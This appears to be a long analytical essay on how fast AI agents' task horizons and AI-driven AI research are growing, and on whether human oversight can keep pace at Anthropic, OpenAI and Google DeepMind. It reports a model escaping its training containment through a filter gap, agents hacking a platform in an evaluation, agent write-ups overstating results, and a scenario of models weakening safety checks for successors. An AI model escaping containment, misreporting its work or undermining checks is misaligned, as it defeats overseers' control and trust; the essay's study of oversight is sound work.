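| Best public model | November 2026 | 27 hours |

The figures for GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 come from *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), and the GPT-4 figure comes from Fithian. Going from two seconds to an hour takes nearly 11 doublings, or one every seven months over the six years to March 2025.

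The table suggests that the horizon recently doubled every 4.2 months, going from one hour to 27 in 20 months, which is slightly slower than the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues. But the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks. METR had warned in February, in its *Progress Report* (2026), that the best models were completing almost everything in the old set, and in May it began labelling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. A change of tasks can change a model's measured horizon even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in August 2025 and about two hours in an article from April 2026, probably because METR had revised its tasks in between.

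Forecasts made before the new tasks arrived also suggest that progress has sped up. Early in 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The best public model had passed that by November.

One explanation for the change is that AI companies began using far more reinforcement learning in 2024. In this kind of training, a model tries many tasks, and the behavior that earns good scores is strengthened. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the doubling time would move back towards seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer increase it so easily. So far the doubling time shows no sign of lengthening.

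*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the rate of progress had changed. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models.

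In the growth models, a single switch to a steeper line corresponds to a one-off rise in the AI system's growth rate a, with the feedback k still at zero, so it isn't compounding. But Epoch AI's analysis can't rule out compounding, because on any one measure, several curves that keep accelerating fitted about as well as the single switch. The line might steepen again, for example, if AI speeds up AI research.

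Measuring the length of tasks AI agents can finish is becoming expensive, which leaves METR, itself an overseer, with a volume gap. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. If task lengths have to keep up with the models, that cost also doubles every 3.6 months.

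### Work that is hard to mark

All the horizons in the table come from tasks whose answers a program can check. Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks of this kind, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They found that the models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment.

In one of these, models designed new tests of AI capability and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. It also quotes METR as calling newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this work, when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These accounts seem to conflict, but both can be true if the bar is somewhat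 lower than the one METR would use in its own research. Most likely, the best designs were nearly good enough. Calling them borderline useful would be generous, but going from clearly bad to nearly good in a year is still fast.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. METR had already been using a collection of rated arguments for this purpose, according to its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). No program can decide whether an argument about ethics is good, so the only available standard is the judgment of people who are good at evaluating such arguments.

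Individual models show a similar split. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. Mythos 5.2 followed in the autumn, and METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier public model, "on verifiable tasks".

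Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this uneven progress. It requires a score, which is easy to produce for code and mathematics but slow to produce and open to dispute for a choice of research direction. The unevenness matters for oversight because scoring arguments and designing tests are part of the overseer's job. AI tools have been improving from a lower base in the areas where people most need help with checking.

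### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in the course of their work, rather than tasks written for a benchmark. Without human intervention, agents finished 46% of the tasks estimated to take two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

A success rate of 46% puts the 50% horizon at two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The growth rate looks closer to METR's. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, going from 23% to 46% corresponds to nearly two doublings of the horizon, or roughly one every four months. The calculation also assumes that researchers delegated the same sort of work in both periods. If they gave the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, true growth was faster.

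Success rates vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Checking a training run is a form of oversight, so AI can already do some of the overseer's work fairly reliably.

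In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is hard to reconcile with failing more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks two months later, unless the intern succeeds only some of the time. An intern that finished a three-day project one time in five would be useful, but somebody would have to read all five attempts.

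Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own office work, which includes graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and none met the standard for an employee.

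### Is the benchmark misleading?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and executives sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading because its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and because agents do substantially worse when people, rather than a program, judge the whole piece of work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company data to argue that the chart badly misleads readers about both current ability and future growth. He calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when he compares the companies' data with the estimate for the most capable model on 1 September. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more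 slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

The larger ratios are easier to doubt. Naam's benchmark figure for 1 September is 26.7 hours at 80% success, so a ratio of 133 implies that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes. But he got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from METR's tests, and one of the objections he answers is that this index may be the wrong measure. METR's own November results support the objection, because they give the best public model a 50% horizon of 27 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same is true of the newer model, its 80% horizon is about five hours, which is still some 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes but far less than 133 times.

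Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to fix a bug that is in somebody else's system. Suppose 15% of requests are like this. To finish 80% of all requests, the agent would have to finish 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, that would shorten the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under five, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 2 hours 17 minutes to about an hour and a half. If 20% or more were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. The 15% is invented, but the example shows why Naam's choice of an 80% threshold makes the benchmark look especially bad.

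The two sets of human times may not match either. METR times people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code. The same task could then count as eight hours at METR and three at OpenAI. Finally, Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the ones Naam studied. He can't settle that because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

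Naam is right not to expect an agent with a 27-hour horizon to complete half of the 27-hour jobs in an ordinary office. His argument about growth is weaker, because it rests on four months of data at the 80% threshold, and the rise from 23% to 46% is evidence against it.

In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler likewise found the doubling time much more reliable than the horizons. The reanalysis allows for errors in the human times by a factor of 2.3, which would put the November figure between 12 and 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats some professionals is harder than the successful times indicate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, since those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to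 check this.

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a large set of mathematical programming puzzles and concluded that the horizons were specific to that benchmark, because they depended on the choice of human baseline and the type of task.

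### Better software around the same model

A published time horizon measures a model together with its scaffolding software, so the same model would have a shorter horizon with worse scaffolding. Before each full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes whatever causes spurious failures.

GPT-5's record gives a rough idea of how much scaffolding can add. Among tasks near its horizon, it always succeeded on a third and sometimes succeeded on another third. If a scaffold ran each task six times and always picked a successful attempt when there was one, the success rate would rise from about 50% to about 67%. On GPT-5's curve, that is equivalent to extending the horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to more than five hours, a gain of 1.2 doublings without any retraining. At the current pace, new models take over four months to achieve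 the same gain.

Repeated attempts help only if the successful one can be identified. If automatic tests can identify it, six attempts require only computing time. Otherwise, the engineer has to read six versions of the refund code instead of one, and the scaffolding has made her volume gap worse. Repeated attempts therefore help agents most on work that needs the least oversight.

Progress didn't speed up on Epoch AI's fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't focused their recent training on such restricted settings. Some of the faster progress on the other measures may therefore come from models learning to use tools and long working sessions. The evidence is thin, though, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of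 results from before reasoning models.

### The same tool in the overseer's hands

People can use the new models too. METR used to measure how much this helps by comparing developers' working times with and without AI, but the comparison became unreliable. Some developers left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

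METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving every participant an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

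The two models are about four months apart, and at the current pace agents' time horizons grow about 2.2-fold in that time. If assisted people became 1.8 times as fast over the same period, the skill gap between agents and unassisted people would have more than doubled, while agents' horizon measured in assisted human hours would have risen by only about a fifth. One pilot on one task can't establish this, but it roughly matches what the growth models predict when improvements in AI make both agents and assisted people more capable.

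The horizons METR measures for AI agents depend on how it times its human experts. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that on one group of METR's tasks, the people being timed were allowed to use AI. This makes people faster, so the tasks count as shorter and the agents' horizons come out lower. If METR timed everybody again each year with the latest tools, its curve would probably rise more slowly, and it would be a better measure of the gap between agents and overseers who use AI themselves.

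The pilot measured people doing a task, but an overseer has to judge an agent's work. The pilot's task also had an obvious measure of success. Participants could run the program, see how long it took, and know at once whether Fable 5's suggestions had worked. An overseer who must score an argument or assess a research plan has no such test, and the models perform below human level on those jobs. She also still has to read and think about the output at human speed. The same upgrade is therefore likely to help the agent more than the overseer.

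The difference matters most for work that can be only partly checked. SWE-bench gives AI systems real bug reports from open-source projects and uses automatic tests to decide whether their fixes work. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows*, human maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. An agent can train against the tests millions of times, but the engineer reading the refund code has to catch what the tests miss, and a model that is better at passing tests doesn't necessarily make that easier.

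## AI that speeds up AI research

The faster growth in time horizons may be an early sign of compounding if it comes from AI speeding up AI research. Most of the evidence on whether this is happening is internal to the AI companies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had people working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

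METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

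The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

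METR could also include models that Anthropic never released, by dating them from the day most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely. An overseer who saw only public releases could reasonably have missed it.

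The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, but readers then have to trust METR on the points that matter most. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is one reason to trust it.

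### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Estimating how much AI sped up research at Anthropic requires measuring how much the pace changed, listing the other possible causes, and estimating how much they explain, because there is no version of the company without AI agents to compare it with. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Hiring is harder to dismiss, because one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR judged, with substantial uncertainty, that other causes played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace by October 2026.

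If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI would have sped up progress by about 60%. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the speedup would be about 30%.

New training methods could make it harder to tell what caused the gains, because companies tend to adopt several at once. Epoch AI ran into this problem with reasoning models, which were introduced as companies were using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power for answering questions. A similar discovery at Anthropic in late 2025 would have raised its models' benchmark scores even if AI agents had not contributed to it. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the comparison period, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores harder to interpret.

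Researchers' own estimates of their speedup don't settle the matter. In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary of that survey had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

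The direction of METR's result is more convincing than its size. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the boost is modest or very large.

### Why faster coding isn't the same as faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that researchers' output still more than doubled if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a simple economic model where coding and everything else count equally, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output.

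Suppose a researcher spends one day choosing an experiment, two days coding it and two days waiting for it to run. If an agent did the coding instantly, the five days would shrink to three. That is a 1.67x speed-up, the most that faster coding could achieve. She could run several experiments at once, but they would compete for the same chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. The extra experiments help, but they are probably the ones that looked least promising before.

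Cotra uses METR's result to work out how much AI must be helping each researcher. Capability depends on training compute times algorithmic efficiency. If the overall rate of progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must more than double. For example, if algorithms used to supply half of all progress, their contribution must triple.

Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. Tripling output with the same compute then takes nine times the labour. The table extends this calculation to other starting points.

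| Algorithms' share of earlier progress | Speed-up in algorithmic progress needed | Speed-up in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Four fifths | 2.3 | 5.1 |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. That favours the bottom row. Cotra adds an allowance for discoveries getting harder to find and arrives at roughly 10, which she notes is surprisingly close to the 12 from the staff polls. The match is weak support because small changes to the assumptions change the answer a lot. If compute mattered twice as much as labour, the middle row would require nearly 16 times the labour.

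By this calculation, AI could have doubled the pace of progress only if it has sped up nearly everything researchers do, including choosing what to try, or if computing power limits research less than many people think. If neither is true, METR has overestimated AI's share. Epoch AI has begun to investigate this more directly by splitting AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current systems automate each one.

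### A steady pace at Google and two failed research tests

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code while an internal capability index rose at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If every change took equal effort, removing people from the other 12% would make coding only about 14% faster, although AI also saves time on the changes that people steer. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Argon's model card lists Google DeepMind's warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached".

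The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). He may have been using the term loosely, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements rather than an interview. Still, both accounts came from Google, and no outside group has published an assessment of Google DeepMind like METR's of Anthropic.

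Google's data show that a company can hand most of its coding to AI and see no change in its rate of progress, but they don't refute METR's conclusion, which is about a different company.

In a more demanding test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

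The agents' write-ups also overstated their results, so a research manager would have had to check the experiments to learn how well the project had gone. These failures would have wasted her time as well as money.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar results from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. These authors knew the problems unusually well, but two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to satisfy when an agent approaches their question differently.

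These failures are compatible with a real speed-up at Anthropic. People there choose the research questions and throw out bad results, so the agents can be useful even if they can't run a project alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

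### Has the speed-up started to compound?

The pace could have averaged 1.9 times the old rate over the year because it jumped to that level in October 2025 and stayed there, or because it started at the old rate and rose steadily, as the feedback model predicts. In the second case, the feedback strength k is about 0.10 a month, and the pace by October 2026 would be 3.2 times the old rate.

METR estimates that the current pace is about twice the old rate, which fits a step better than steady compounding, though METR would not have been surprised by three times. Over the next year, Anthropic would make 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate with a step, and about six years' worth with steady compounding.

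Successive estimates have risen. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and one of about 1.7 from the documentation for a Haiku model. METR's estimate is 1.9. Part of the increase comes from adding unreleased models to the data, so it doesn't show that the pace itself rose between estimates.

Even a one-time speedup caused by AI would be feedback, but the feedback could run out. For instance, once agents write nearly all the code, raising their share can't provide another boost of the same size. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a serious possibility, but one year of data can't establish that the acceleration compounds.

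### Slowing down so that checking can catch up

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In the lag model, slower progress reduces a trusted checker's disadvantage while the slowdown lasts.

A pause in training lets testers catch up, but once training resumes, each new model needs as much testing as before and the lag returns. The benefit lasts only if the company uses the pause to make testing faster or build better safeguards.

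OpenAI has tried pausing twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a July evaluation in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach its critical threshold for hacking ability.

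The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that a research model had escaped its restricted training environment through a gap it found in the filter on internet address lookups, and that the kill switch had failed.

The second pause hardly affected the skill gap, since time horizons grow by about 7% in eleven days at the current pace. The changes OpenAI made afterwards matter more. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now has no live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These changes restore overseers' ability to stop a system but don't help them judge its work.

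OpenAI also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Only the first review can interrupt feedback, because a model can help build its successor as soon as researchers have it, months before customers do. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. If a company slowed only its releases, its internal research could continue at full speed while outsiders tested increasingly outdated models.

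#### The competitive objection

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that whoever automates AI research first stands to gain a decisive advantage, which gives companies a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that agreement may be hard to reach. Anthropic's position illustrates the difficulty, since Amodei made his appeal in the middle of the assessment that found his company accelerating, and the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

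The objection is weaker for a company already ahead. It could use some of its lead for testing and stay in first place, provided it knows how big the lead is. It could also assign more of its AI agents to checking without anyone else's agreement. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through. The result would have been some of the best available evidence on whether faster research also benefits the overseers.

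#### The measurement objection

Any agreement to slow down needs a measure of speed. Training compute can be counted, but Kaplan explains why a limit on it could miss most of what matters. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year.

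Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on the total compute used for experiments might therefore slow progress more than a limit on single training runs, but would be harder for outsiders to check.

Measuring capability directly has its own problems, as Anthropic's safety policy illustrates. Cotra reports that the policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

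In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration too. A threshold of 2 is hard to enforce when reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 and the company being measured decides which evidence to publish.

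Assessments also take time. At the current pace, time horizons would have grown by about 60% during the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic. Permanently embedded assessors, which Amodei has proposed, would at least not have to start from scratch each time.

### When AI builds the tools that check AI

Pacing gives overseers more time, but they also need tools that still work on the next model. AI increasingly writes those tools, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines where that could lead. It is by six reviewers who each spent about a day a week for three months on one of Google DeepMind's public safety cases.

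In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it understood its situation and was as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short, so the company concluded that it couldn't cause such harm.

The reviewers describe a possibility that this argument leaves out, in which a model in use today weakens the company's safety infrastructure and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, but it needn't have bad aims, because staff who rely too much on AI can gradually neglect their safeguards.

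For example, the engineer reviewing refund code might let this year's agent write the automated tests that next year's agent has to pass. If the tests miss a certain kind of error, she may not notice, because she didn't write them and they have always worked. Next year's agent could then make that error, by accident or on purpose, and still pass. Each year she understands a little less of how the checking works, so human oversight weakens even if every agent looks safe when she approves it.

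The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it, and an AI-written change to a monitoring system could do the same.

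The reviewers hadn't seen Google DeepMind's internal safety documents, so this is a scenario rather than a finding about the company. AI-written tests may also be better than the ones people had time to write before, so relying on them could make the company safer at first. But the lag model depends on an older, well-tested checker staying reliable. If the systems it checks helped to build it, or helped to write the tests it passed, its age no longer gives much assurance that it is reliable. A company can reduce the risk by having people or an independently tested model build some of the checks, and by occasionally planting known faults to see whether the checks catch them.

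## Human attention at Anthropic

The agents that speed up Anthropic's research also produce work that somebody has to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 16 October 2026) measures how much work the agents do and how the company's staff cope with it. It is a useful dated record of a volume gap.

The study draws on logs of agent use, employment records, calendars, Slack activity, a staff survey, interviewers' notes on job candidates, and output measures for different jobs, such as code for engineers and contracts for lawyers. The researchers also interviewed 17 employees.

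### Six agent hours for every employee hour

By August, agents were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, explains how these hours were counted. The count covers only sessions that an employee started and directed, not agents that run entirely by themselves. It adds the time of each helper agent that a session launches. It leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, but shorter waits may count as work. Employee hours are headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week, which is probably too low for Anthropic.

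Directed and independent agents together first worked more hours than employees in March, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. By August, directed agents alone worked six hours for every employee hour, so that ratio must have doubled every two months or faster. METR's time horizons take nearly twice as long to double. But some of the growth came from employees using agents for the first time, which can't continue once everyone uses them.

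Output rose too, with engineers making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) per person as six months earlier. Anthropic had also tripled in size within a year, so Wilmers and colleagues tried to separate the effect of agents from that of growth. They compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not, allowing for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everybody in the same month. Output increased a lot after engineers took up agents. But as the researchers acknowledge, the engineers didn't start at random times. Some may have started because they had a lot of code to write, in which case their output might have risen anyway. Commits are also a rough measure of work, since ten small ones may achieve no more than one large one.

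### More than anyone can read

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, and lists the results for four groups of staff.

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
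| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Non-technical staff as a whole would need about half the work week to do the reading. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through 9% of it.

These figures are based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for a contract summary but much too fast for code that might contain a bug. But people don't need to read everything an agent writes. Much of it is probably working notes and abandoned attempts, and managers have never read everything their staff write either. The estimate is therefore best treated as a measure of how selective people have to be.

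Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that interactive sessions also spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a cut finger. According to Hochstein, the agents can't judge when to interrupt because they lack good information about what the engineer is doing. Sorting their requests then takes some of the attention she needs for checking.

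The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a waiting agent costs very little and a session left open during lunch may count as waiting. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Some waiting is a good sign for oversight, because an agent that needs approval can't continue until it gets it. Anthropic could nearly eliminate idle time by letting agents approve their own next steps, but that would make its oversight worse.

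Idle time and agent hours are also hard to reconcile. If each session ran a single agent during office hours and was idle 80% of the time, an employee would need about 30 open sessions to keep six agents working. Few people seem to work like that. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by jellyfishresearch, used data from outside Anthropic and found that even people who had at some point run several agents at once spent over 80% of their active time on just one. The six-to-one ratio therefore probably depends heavily on helper agents, whose work the employee may never see directly.

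### Managing agents, or checking them?

Anthropic's staff responded by building tools and routines for managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". This work includes writing standing instructions, planning jobs for groups of agents, building monitoring dashboards, and having one agent review another's output. Some employees have an agent that sorts the requests from their other agents, and some give agents performance reviews. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff.

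Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes 22% as the share of employees' time spent on meta-work, but the study measured the share of sessions. An automatic classifier labeled 2,000 one-line chat summaries as meta-work or not. Random sampling error is too small to explain a rise from 10% to 22%, but the classifier could have mislabeled many of the summaries, since one line gives little information about a session.

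In a staff survey in April, 20% of respondents said their job had changed from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). But managing agents isn't the same as checking their work. Planning a bigger job for more agents counts as meta-work, and it adds to the volume gap.

Even the monitoring tools may not restore much human checking. Suppose the engineer responsible for refunds arrives to find 40 overnight changes and a one-page summary in which an agent reports that all the tests passed and three changes need her attention. If she reads only those three and the agent picked the right ones, the summary has saved her days of work. If the agent failed to recognise a bug in one of the other 37, she won't see it, and she'll probably feel more confident than if she had received no summary. This worry is plausible because when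 Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, the models overstated the results in their write-ups.

A company can find out which of these is happening. Chan and colleagues propose telling an AI to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the company's systems, then counting how many attempts the company's oversight catches. The same experiment could compare engineers who read summaries with engineers who read code. Nothing in the accounts of Anthropic's study suggests that Anthropic ran such a test.

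It did compare the quality of code written by agents and by people. Wilmers and colleagues looked at code that the same person committed in the same month to the same directory, some written by an agent and some by hand. Over the next 90 days, engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than the handwritten code.

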